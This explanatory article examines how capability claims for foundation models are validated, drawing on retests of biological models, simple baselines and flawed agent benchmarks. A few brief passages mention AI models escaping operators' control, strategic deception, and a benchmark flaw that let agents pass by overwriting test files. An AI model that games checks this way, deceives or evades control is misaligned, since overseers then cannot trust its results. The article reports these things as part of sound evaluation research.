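# What overclaimed scientific foundation models teach about validating AI capability evaluations

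## What a foundation model is and what a capability claim asserts

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks. The term dates from 2021. The best-known examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but researchers have also built foundation models for protein sequences, DNA, the gene activity of single cells, and medical images. A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do. Other researchers have since retested many of the biological and medical models and often found that a much simpler method did as well, though some retests used a poor measure of success and understated what the models could do. People who evaluate the most capable general-purpose AI models also find it difficult to justify a capability claim from a test score.

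### How the models work

Developers begin with pretraining, the broadest stage of training, which usually needs no human labels. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026), a review of foundation models in biology, describes the procedure for the protein model ESM2. The training program hides a few amino acids in a protein sequence, the model predicts which ones belong in the gaps, and the program adjusts the model to reduce its errors. It repeats this over millions of sequences. The method suits biology because unlabelled sequences and cell measurements number in the hundreds of millions, while confirmed labels, such as whether a mutation causes disease, are scarce and slow to produce.

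The same idea works for other kinds of data. Evo 2, a DNA model, learns to predict the next nucleotide, or letter, of a sequence. Its training data contained over 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). To train Geneformer, a single-cell model, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues turned each of about 104 million human cells into a list of genes, ordered by how active each gene was relative to its usual level. They then hid some of the entries and trained the model to name them (*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, 2026). *Detection of Disease Features on Retinal OCT Scans Using RETFound* describes how the retinal model RETFound learned from cross-sectional eye scans. The training program cut each scan into small patches, hid 85 per cent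 of them, and had the model reconstruct the picture from the rest.

While processing an input, the model converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* extracted 2,560 numbers for each amino acid from a version of ESM2. It also extracted 4,096 numbers for each nucleotide from Evo 2 and averaged them into one list for the whole gene. A person cannot tell what any single number means, but inputs with similar properties tend to get similar lists, which makes embeddings useful for tasks the developers did not anticipate.

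Researchers reuse a pretrained model in three main ways. Zero-shot use involves no further training at all. To judge a mutation with Evo 2, for instance, a researcher gives the model a stretch of normal DNA and the same stretch with one letter changed. The model assigns each a probability, P, based on the sequences it saw in pretraining, and the score is

log P(changed sequence) − log P(normal sequence).

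A strongly negative score means the change makes the sequence look much less like natural DNA, so the change may be harmful. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model predicts the effects of variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without task-specific fine-tuning. The Arc Institute, which led the work, reports over 90 per cent accuracy in separating benign BRCA1 mutations from potentially harmful ones.

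In probing, researchers leave the foundation model unchanged and train a small added model on its embeddings, using labelled examples. Chen and colleagues used probing to test whether Geneformer's embeddings separate cells by tissue and cell type, using 159 classes. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* uses a simpler variant, which represents each retinal image as 1,024 numbers from RETFound and grades it by the labels of its five nearest neighbours.

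Fine-tuning goes further and continues training the foundation model itself on a smaller dataset for one task. Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023), in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*, pretrained RETFound on 1.6 million unlabelled images, then fine-tuned it on labelled ones for tasks such as detecting eye disease and predicting heart failure. Fine-tuning can work with very little data. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* reports that METL, a protein model pretrained on simulated biophysics, designed working variants of a fluorescent protein after training on only 64 examples. A good score after fine-tuning does not show how much of the ability came from pretraining, because the model also learns from the new labels.

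### What biological models do well

The clearest successes are with proteins. Protein language models learn which parts of a protein touch when the chain folds without being told, and Cai and colleagues count the recovery of these contacts among the field's firm results. Amino acids in contact tend to mutate together over evolution, and the models pick up this pattern. AlphaFold, a more specialised model trained on known structures, predicted protein shapes with near-experimental accuracy in a blind assessment. Protein models also estimate the effects of mutations. On ProteinGym, a benchmark built from more than 200 laboratory experiments, the predictions of models given no task-specific labels correlated consistently but only moderately with measured effects, and no single model was best for all proteins. *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* cautions that such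 correlations do not guarantee a correct prediction for a patient.

Designed molecules are harder to dismiss because someone has to make and test them. The model ProGen generated artificial lysozymes, a type of enzyme, which *From rules to foundation models* describes as about as efficient as natural ones even where as little as 31 per cent of the sequence matched. The research organisation Biohub (2026) reports that, in laboratory tests of proteins designed to bind five targets in cancer and immunology, 36 to 88 per cent of its compact designs bound, as did 15 to 29 per cent of those derived from antibodies. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post on that model's first year, reports that 16 of 285 virus genomes designed with a fine-tuned version yielded viruses that multiplied and inhibited the intended bacteria. That success rate of about 6 per cent is remarkable for whole viral genomes, though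 it would be low for a prediction tool. These last figures come from the developers.

Cai and colleagues organise the mixed record around a model's "knowledge boundary", the range of data, questions and circumstances for which a user can trust its answers. They trace the boundary to five design choices: the data, the architecture, the training scheme, the evaluation scheme and the way people use the finished model. ESM2, for example, cannot score a change in DNA because its vocabulary contains only amino acids. Other limits are harder to see. In retests collected by the review, plain methods matched foundation models on several single-cell tasks and on predicting how a cell responds to an altered gene, though one recent reply found that several foundation models outperform the plain methods under a better metric. The review explains that biology is especially prone to such disputes because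 nobody knows most of the rules that govern a genome. Any fluent reader can check whether a language model writes grammatical English, but it is difficult to tell whether a biological model has learned the rules or a shortcut through the test.

### From a score to a decision

A headline such as "AI model can select patients for treatment" compresses several statements into one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate the measurement (15 of 20 olympiad problems solved) from its interpretation (skill at competition algebra) and from the claim that someone builds on it (human-level mathematical reasoning). With the comparison and the eventual decision added, a capability claim has five steps:

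1. The model scored X on test T.
2. X beats the right comparison.
3. T stands for ability A.
4. A will hold in new settings.
5. So a certain decision is justified.

In a hypothetical example, a company pretrains a model on microscope images of tumours and fine-tunes it to predict who will respond to a drug. The test set has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 responded. The model predicts correctly for 850 of the 1,000 patients, and the company announces that the model can choose who should receive the drug.

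The score may be unsound if the training data included other images of the same patients. Suppose the company kept the training and test patients separate, so that 85 per cent is a sound figure for unseen patients and step 1 holds. The company compares this with the 78 per cent scored by an older neural network. Step 2 fails because answering "no response" for everybody would have scored 80 per cent, and a rule based on tumour stage alone scores 86.

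Suppose instead that the rule scores only 81 per cent, so the model is ahead. But most of the responders came from one hospital, whose laboratory stains its slides a little bluer, and the model has learned to detect the stain. It beat the right comparison, but the test did not measure an ability to read tumours. If the company balances the data across hospitals and the model keeps its lead, step 3 looks much better supported. Then a clinic in another country tries the model on patients at an earlier stage of disease, and accuracy drops to 70 per cent.

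Something close to that last failure has occurred in real results. Zhou and colleagues measured how well RETFound grades diabetic eye disease, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When they fine-tuned the model on part of the MESSIDOR-2 image collection, it scored 0.884 on the rest of that collection. When they fine-tuned it on a different collection, it scored 0.738 on MESSIDOR-2. It still outscored every rival they tried, so its advantage over other models held on images from a new collection even though its performance dropped.

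Finally, suppose the invented model stays 85 per cent accurate wherever doctors try it. Of its 150 errors, 90 are responders whom it labels as non-responders. Its ability is real and general, but withholding the drug based on its output would still be a bad decision, because it would deny the drug to 45 per cent of the people who could benefit. Using the same output to pick patients for a further test might be sensible.

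An overclaim goes further than its evidence supports, which in this scheme means asserting a later step using evidence for an earlier one. It may not be dishonest, since *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that companies and researchers may overstate a model's capabilities intentionally or unintentionally. The model may also still be useful. Salaudeen and colleagues object to discarding a test just because it cannot support the broadest interpretation of its results. For example, olympiad results are weak evidence of human-level reasoning in general but quite good evidence that a system can solve textbook linear algebra. An overclaim can therefore sometimes be corrected by narrowing the claim instead of gathering more evidence.

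Psychologists, who often measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly, study step 3 under the name construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a definition that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl (1955) and describes two ways a test can lose construct validity. The test may cover only part of the ability, or something irrelevant may affect the score, as the blue stain did. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the first problem. Some mathematics contests forbid calculators, so their questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a benchmark that borrows those questions gives little evidence of how a model handles awkward numbers. Repeating the test does not help, because a benchmark can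 return the same score every time while missing the same part of the ability.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 53.4 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark had construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark presented without evidence of construct validity may still be valid, but readers have to take step 3 on trust.

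Data leakage undermines a lower step in the chain. It occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during training, even if no test case is copied exactly. Cai and colleagues point out that a high score may reflect recall if the test proteins have close evolutionary relatives among the training proteins. Researchers call leakage contamination when a language model's training text includes benchmark questions or answers.

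Many of these faults are found only through independent re-evaluation, a test of a published model by people other than its developers. Developers usually choose the tasks, the competing models and the metric. A second group will choose differently, but its results need the same scrutiny. *Beyond the Black Box* tested Evo 2 on ACVRL1, a gene involved in a blood-vessel disorder. On a shared set of variants, Evo 2 scored 0.708 and the specialised protein model AlphaMissense scored 0.935, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. The gap is large, and it is a good reason not to assume that the BRCA1 result holds for every gene. But the set held only 39 variants, 11 of them benign, and the paper had also entered two purpose-built classifiers of its own in the comparison.

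### Capability evaluations of frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Capability evaluations test what these models can do, with tasks ranging from multiple-choice science questions to software projects that would take a skilled engineer days. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or escaping its operators' control. Developers run many of these tests themselves, often before a release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, run their own, generally with access that the developer grants. The results inform company decisions about release and, increasingly, law.

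The five steps apply here with little change. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions whose scores are often used to support broad claims about reasoning. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the most important claim is often that a model *cannot* do something. A low score supports that claim only if the testers got the model's best work out of it. Researchers call this elicitation, and it covers the prompts, tools, computing time and extra training used in a test. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. A claim that a model is safe because it failed a test can therefore be an overclaim in the same sense as a claim that it is brilliant because it passed.

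High scores on these tests can also mislead. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) provides a rubric for studies of whether humans might lose control of AI systems, with three grades: reasonable, to be read with caution, and insufficient. A study must distinguish the behaviour it targets from similar behaviours to earn the top grade for construct validity. For example, a model that states a falsehood may be strategically deceiving users or telling them what they seem to want to hear, and counting false statements alone cannot distinguish the two.

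## Comparison with simple baselines

Judging a new model's score requires comparing it with a simple baseline, a plain method such as an average or a linear model that the new model should beat on the same test. Biologists have argued about baselines most in perturbation prediction, the task of predicting how gene activity in a cell changes when a researcher alters a gene or adds a drug. Good predictions would save a great deal of laboratory work, since just 102 genes make 5,151 possible pairs to test and a human cell has about 20,000 genes. The developers of several single-cell models claimed that their models could make such predictions, in some cases for genes not altered in the training data.

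Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested those claims in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They ran five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Geneformer, scBERT and UCE were not designed to predict the effects of gene perturbations, so the researchers added a linear step that turned these models' embeddings into predictions of gene activity.

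### Altering two genes at once

The first test used data from an experiment by Norman and colleagues on K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line. They used a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR to increase the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They measured the activity of 19,264 genes after each alteration and in untreated control cells. The values are logarithms, so adding on this scale corresponds to multiplying activity in the cell.

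Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all 100 single alterations and 62 randomly chosen pairs, then had them predict the other 62 pairs. They repeated this five times with different random splits. The error for each pair was

error = √ Σ (predicted activity − observed activity)²,

where the sum runs over the 1,000 genes most active in control cells.

They set two baselines against the models. The "no change" baseline predicts that every gene stays at its control level. The additive baseline takes the activity after altering gene A, adds the activity after altering gene B, and subtracts the control level so as not to count it twice:

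predicted activity = A + B − control.

Suppose a gene has an activity of 5.0 in control cells, 6.2 when gene A is boosted and 5.5 when gene B is boosted. The additive baseline predicts 6.2 + 5.5 − 5.0 = 6.7 for the pair. If the measured value is 6.3, this prediction is off by 0.4, while the "no change" prediction of 5.0 is off by 1.3. Neither baseline uses the 62 training pairs.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they scored by correlation instead of distance and when they looked at other sets of genes, including those whose activity changed most.

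Adding two numbers doesn't require a complex model, so the interesting gene pairs are arguably those where addition fails. Biologists call such a deviation from the sum a genetic interaction. In the full data, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. To test whether the models could find these interactions, the researchers flagged each case where a model's prediction differed from the additive one by more than a threshold, and tried every possible threshold. The additive baseline can't be tested this way because its predictions never differ from the additive ones, but the "no change" baseline can. In the example, it predicts 5.0 where addition gives 6.7, which amounts to predicting that the two effects cancel out.

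No model detected interactions better than that simple baseline. The models mostly predicted "buffering", where the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the two single effects. They rarely predicted synergy, where it is larger, and were seldom right when they did. This is partly because, for most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same value whichever genes the experimenters had altered, and the predictions from GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the measurements.

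### Altering a gene for the first time

The additive baseline needs measurements of each gene altered on its own. The developers of GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation claimed that their models could do a harder task, predicting the effects of altering genes that are never altered in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this on three datasets from experiments that reduced the activity of single genes, each with 24 to 210 unseen alterations. They left out scFoundation, because the data lacked most of the genes it requires, and CPA, because it cannot do this task.

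The simplest baseline here is the training mean. It averages gene activity over all the alterations in the training data and gives that average as the answer for every new one. The other baseline is a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

- Y is the table of measured activity, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each altered gene.
- G describes each measured gene by a short list of numbers.
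- P describes each altered gene in the same way. The small T means that the table is turned on its side so that the multiplication works.
- W is a grid of weights that links the two descriptions. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that bring the right-hand side closest to Y.
- b is each gene's average activity over the training alterations, which is the training mean again.

The linear model therefore starts from the mean and adds a correction that depends on which gene the experimenters altered. If each list held only one number, say 2.0 for the measured gene and 0.5 for the altered gene, a weight of 0.3 would give a correction of 2.0 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3. Adding this to a mean of 5.1 would give a prediction of 5.4.

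In practice each list held ten numbers, extracted from the training data with principal component analysis, a standard compression method. W is therefore a 10-by-10 grid with only 100 weights. An altered gene is usually also one of the measured genes, so its row in G can serve as its row in P, which lets the model handle a gene that nobody altered in training.

None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either the training mean or this linear model. To test whether pretraining had at least produced useful descriptions of genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took the gene embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation and used them as G in the linear model. With these embeddings, the linear model beat the training mean and did as well as or better than scGPT itself. But it did not consistently beat the linear model that had extracted its ten numbers from the training data.

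The linear model consistently outperformed everything else when P came from another perturbation dataset, with data from one cell line used to make predictions about the other. Pretraining on perturbation data therefore helped, while pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells added little. The result also shows that the measurements were not too noisy for any model to beat the mean, so that can't explain the foundation models' failure.

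### Why the original comparisons looked better

The earlier papers had reported large gains. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2023) found that GEARS reduced prediction error by 30 to 50 per cent for single genes that were not altered in its training data. It also improved the share of correct picks among its ten top-ranked gene pairs by more than 40 per cent for four of five types of interaction.

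The single-gene tests compared performance against CPA, a "no change" prediction, and a model that inferred which genes regulate which and passed the effect along that network. They did not include the training mean. Roohani and colleagues noted that "a naive model could simply add the perturbational effects" of two genes, but they used this idea mainly to explain what an interaction is.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some of these comparisons were easy to win. CPA's developers never designed it to predict unseen alterations, and it also did particularly badly on the gene pairs. The paper that introduced scGPT included a linear model, but that model appears to have been set up to predict no change for any unseen gene. A reader who saw "linear model" among the baselines would have assumed that the developers had tested scGPT against a sound simple alternative. A baseline can't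 be judged by its name, because a linear model that adds a correction to the training mean is far harder to beat than one that defaults to the control level.

A model can lose to a simple baseline because the retesters ran it badly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review the benchmark code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports results from the original version. For UCE, the team filled in the measured activity of the altered genes, acknowledging that this might give UCE an unfair advantage. But the team may have put the models at a disadvantage by mostly keeping the default settings and limiting fine-tuning to three days, which gave scFoundation only five passes through the data.

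They also list limits of the data. They used only four datasets, chosen because the original papers had used them. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as a test on unfamiliar data, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of cell. They describe all four datasets as coming from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's developers had excluded from its training data because such cells carry many mutations. They also kept alterations that had not changed the activity of their target gene.

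### Other retests, and better baselines

In *Benchmarking foundation cell models for post-perturbation RNA-seq prediction*, Csendes, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different measure. They fine-tuned scGPT and scFoundation on four datasets and compared them with the training mean and with random forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees. The input to one random forest was each altered gene's entries in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do. Another used scGPT's embeddings. The scores are correlations between the predicted and measured change from control, where 1 is perfect.

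| Method | Adamson | Norman | Replogle K562 | Replogle RPE1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.711 | 0.557 | 0.373 | 0.628 |
| scGPT | 0.641 | 0.554 | 0.327 | 0.596 |
| scFoundation | 0.552 | 0.459 | 0.269 | 0.471 |
| Random forest, Gene Ontology | 0.739 | 0.586 | 0.480 | 0.648 |
| Random forest, scGPT embeddings | 0.727 | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.635 |

The scores for scGPT were close to those its developers had published, so careless handling probably doesn't explain the results. On the Norman data, scGPT and the training mean score almost the same. The last row suggests that scGPT's embeddings contain useful information that the fine-tuned model does not use.

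scGPT did beat the training mean on the 20 genes whose activity changed most. But that list often included the very gene that the experimenters had altered. Predicting that a gene becomes less active after someone suppresses it is trivial, and scGPT's score fell when Csendes and colleagues removed those genes.

They also explain that the training mean does well on the Adamson data because the experiment targeted genes involved in one cellular system. Most of the alterations had similar effects (the median correlation between pairs was 0.662), so their average is a good prediction for each one. In the Replogle K562 data, where the median correlation was 0.117, the best method beat the training mean by 0.107, compared with 0.028 on the Adamson data. Matching the mean on the Adamson data is therefore weak evidence against a model, since even a very good one could beat it only slightly.

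In *PertEval-scFM*, Wenteler, Occhetta and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of whether the embeddings help without fine-tuning the foundation model. They fed embeddings from the same five foundation models into a small neural network, which predicted the effects of single and double alterations in the Norman data. According to the project's code page, *PertEval*, the foundation models had been trained on between about 5 million cells (scBERT) and 50 million (scFoundation). The benchmark also makes the test progressively harder by reducing the similarity between training and test cases. *Rethinking One Gene, One Token* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, gives the difficulty scale as 0 to 0.7 for the Norman data and mentions two further tasks with the Replogle data.

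The embeddings improved little on simple baselines, and Wenteler and colleagues found them weakest on strong or unusual alterations. In *add PertEval-scFM* (2024), a GitHub discussion, the first author wrote that the embeddings captured average effects at best and that GEARS outperformed them. GEARS therefore beat the foundation models' embeddings in one study but did not consistently beat a linear model in another. These results do not conflict, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of GEARS.

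Later work suggests that linear models are not always the strongest simple baselines. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets. A random forest with Gene Ontology descriptions came first overall, and a random forest with scFoundation embeddings came second. Both beat GEARS and the simple linear models. A simple method is a stronger baseline when it has good information about genes, and a foundation model can supply some of that information. The study used default settings for every method, which may have held back the more complex ones.

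The way data is prepared can also make a baseline look strong. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, studied a simpler version of the task, which asks only whether a gene's activity changes, or whether it goes up or down. Their "majority vote" baseline, which gives the most common answer for each gene, was right 62 to 80 per cent of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data. There, a method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases did as well as methods based on large language models.

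Developers have begun to include these comparisons themselves. *scDFM* (2026), which introduces a new perturbation model, compares it with a linear regression from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues and with the average of control cells, which is the same as the "no change" baseline. Researchers still disagree about whether foundation models beat simple baselines at this task. Some argue that the metrics were at fault, and a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out."

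### Agents that do nothing

For frontier models, the simplest baseline is an agent that does nothing. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a customer database, to carry out a task in several steps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of such agents. One was τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers under the rules of an airline or a shop. The scoring program mainly compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left.

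Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, which an agent can also achieve by returning an empty response. Zhu and colleagues found that this idle agent passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. The idle agent scored 6 per cent on the shop tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure from the official scoring program, which passed an empty attempt on 5 of 115 shop tasks.

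The comparison does not show that the GPT-4o agent was less useful than an idle agent, which can never book a flight. The total score combined success on possible requests with success on impossible ones. An agent could reach 35 per cent by completing many bookings, or by giving up on every request and accidentally failing a few of the impossible ones. Separate scores for possible and impossible requests would have distinguished these agents.

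Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability in question, whether the scoring identifies success correctly, and whether the developers report their results properly, including suitable baselines. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in their tasks, seven in their scoring, and all ten in their reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could score 100 per cent without solving any tasks by overwriting the files that contained the tests. Faults could also lower scores. In one part of OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score by 28 percentage points.

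Another fault in τ-bench's airline tasks, described in *PolicyBank* (2026), was that some official answers contradicted the rules the agent was meant to follow. A later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, according to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), including all seven in which that paper had independently found ambiguous rules. But the new version left one ambiguous clause as it was. Two tasks depend on that clause, and the new version requires opposite answers to them, settling each through the customer's instructions.

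*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed with the checklist in mind. Agents handle requests across simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Slack. Each task's model solution uses at least three different tools, and an agent must pass every applicable check to succeed. An agent that does nothing should therefore have little chance of passing. The benchmark's developers report that it meets 28 of the 33 applicable checklist items, the highest total among six benchmarks they assessed.

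The best combination of model and software in MultiVerse succeeded 70.0 per cent of the time. That figure also needs a comparison, because MultiVerse includes a task only if a randomly chosen strong model had failed it without help. Everyday requests would probably be easier.

Outperforming an agent that does nothing is little evidence of capability. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published machine-learning methods in science, compares them with a stronger baseline, a procedure that only tunes the existing method's settings, such as its learning rate. If this routine tuning produces the same gain, the agent's apparent discovery was not needed to get it. The additive baseline served much the same purpose for gene pairs.

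### Multiple-choice tests without the question

Many tests of knowledge are multiple choice, and the usual baseline is random guessing, which scores 25 per cent with four options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, built a stronger baseline by training a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39 per cent on MMLU, a widely used test that draws on human examinations. It scored 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing should score only 10 per cent because the test's makers had raised the number of options from four to ten to make it harder.

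The extra options in MMLU-Pro may be responsible, because a language model wrote them, and machine-written wrong answers can differ in style from human-written right answers. Such cues have been hard to remove from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. After other researchers found that picking the odd one out of four options often gave the right answer, its makers released a version with only two. Chandak and colleagues' model scored 83 per cent on that version without seeing the questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

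Subtracting these figures from the scores of frontier models would be wrong. Chandak and colleagues trained their model specifically to spot the cues, and when they only prompted the same model, its score on MMLU-Pro fell to 23 per cent. Their result shows how much information about the answer the options contain, but a model that can read the question may not use that information at all.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the questions and read the reasoning that some of them wrote before answering. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent on ARC, a test of school science. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false options or worked out what the question must have been. On ARC,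 when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the real one 83 per cent of the time if it then answered correctly, but only 9 per cent of the time if it answered wrongly.

Reconstructing a missing question is itself a skill, arguably a harder one than answering the question. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that some models had seen the questions in training, although no guess matched word for word. A frontier model's score without the question is harder to interpret than that of the idle agent on τ-bench, which plainly had no ability, because the model's score combines flaws in the test with real knowledge.

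*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, tries to separate the two. It has three strong models answer each item without the question and looks for shortcuts in how they succeed. Models were much more accurate on items they could answer from the options alone but, if anything, slightly less accurate on items with an actual shortcut.

Chandak and colleagues prefer to remove the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the official one. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, they compared the grades from both methods with those of an exact checking program. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, multiple choice scored 0.26 and their method scored 0.97, even with a small model doing the checking. On other tests, some models' rankings also changed with the format, so the format can affect which model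 appears better.

### People as the baseline

The baseline for the broadest claims about frontier models is usually human performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, argues that readers cannot fully interpret a capability claim unless they know how a professional would do on the same task. Human baselines are often missing or poorly described. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports that introduce tests of how well models understand images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated how much time the people had.

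Even a well-known baseline can be ambiguous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that experts with doctoral-level knowledge scored 65 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they later identified themselves. A model that scored 70 per cent would beat the experts by the first figure but not the second. The ambiguity did not matter for long, because frontier models went from a best score of 39 per cent in late 2023 to passing both figures within about a year.

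The wording of a result can also blur the comparison. OpenAI's GDPval consists of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, written and graded by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the best model of 2025 matched or beat the human experts on just under half of the tasks. The experts therefore did strictly better on more than half, though counting ties together with the model's wins makes the result sound like parity.

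*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers report human scores and any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and provide another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or a summary of expert judgement. They should also justify that reference point, because outperforming an earlier model does not by itself show how dangerous a new model is.

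The choice of people matters most when their performance defines the unit of measurement. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set those times have about five years of relevant experience on average and start each task with little background. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

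The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows that the choice of human baseline can greatly change the estimate for a single model while changing a forecast only modestly. Its author calculated a different kind of horizon, based on where a model's success rate crosses that of METR's human testers. For Claude 4.5 Opus, this gave the absurd figure in the title, which is more than 800,000 years. When the author assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon dropped to 35.9 minutes. Yet the estimated date at which AI would reach human level on this measure moved only from early to late 2026.

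## Metrics that cannot tell a good model from an average guess

In the retests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, no deep-learning model consistently beat the training mean, a baseline that makes the same prediction whichever gene is altered. The models may have learned little, or the metrics may have failed to show what they learned. Some common metrics give an average guess a nearly perfect score, which leaves a good model almost no room to score higher. Researchers have since found evidence for both explanations.

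### The shift that altered cells share

Altering a gene often puts a cell under stress or stops it from dividing, so cells with different altered genes can differ from untreated control cells in similar ways. Researchers call this shared difference systematic variation, and models can score higher on a popular metric by predicting it. To calculate the metric, researchers subtract each gene's activity in control cells from both its predicted and its measured activity in altered cells, then correlate the two sets of changes across genes.

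Suppose that three alterations, A, B and C, all shift four measured genes by 2, 1, −1 and −2, and that each also has a small effect of its own:

| Alteration | Own effect | Total change from control |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5, −1, −2 |
| B | 0, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 2, 1.5, −1.5, −2 |
| C | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1, −0.5, −2 |

The small effects cancel across the three alterations, so the average change is the shared shift. Someone who knows nothing about the individual genes can predict 2, 1, −1, −2 every time, and this guess has a correlation of 0.98 with each measured result.

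The alternative is to use the average altered cell as the reference. Subtracting 2, 1, −1, −2 from the predicted and measured changes leaves only what is specific to each alteration. Here are three predictions for A, scored both ways:

| Prediction for A | Predicted change | Correlation, control as reference | Correlation, average altered cell as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 2, 1, −1, −2 | 0.98 | None, as nothing is left to correlate |
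| A's own effect at half its true size | 2.25, 0.75, −1, −2 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| B's result, given by mistake | 2, 1.5, −1.5, −2 | 0.94 | −0.50 |

With control cells as the reference, a model that predicts B's effect for A scores only 0.06 lower than one that predicts A's effect correctly. With the other reference, the gap is 1.5. However, the second metric still gives a perfect score to a prediction that gets the size of the specific effect wrong by half, because correlation measures the pattern of changes and ignores their overall size.

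### How much systematic variation inflates scores

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in ten datasets covering five cell lines. They trained CPA, GEARS and scGPT on three quarters of the alterations in each dataset and tested them on the rest, using three random splits. When they used control cells as the reference and counted all genes, the training mean beat all three models at predicting the effects of single-gene alterations in every dataset.

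They measured systematic variation by comparing the direction of each alteration's change with the direction of the average change, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. This value averaged 0.76 for the Adamson data, 0.50 for the Norman data and 0.32 for the Replogle K562 data. The models scored better on datasets with more systematic variation, with a correlation across the ten datasets of 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. A reader could therefore have roughly predicted GEARS's score on a dataset from how similar the alterations' effects were alone.

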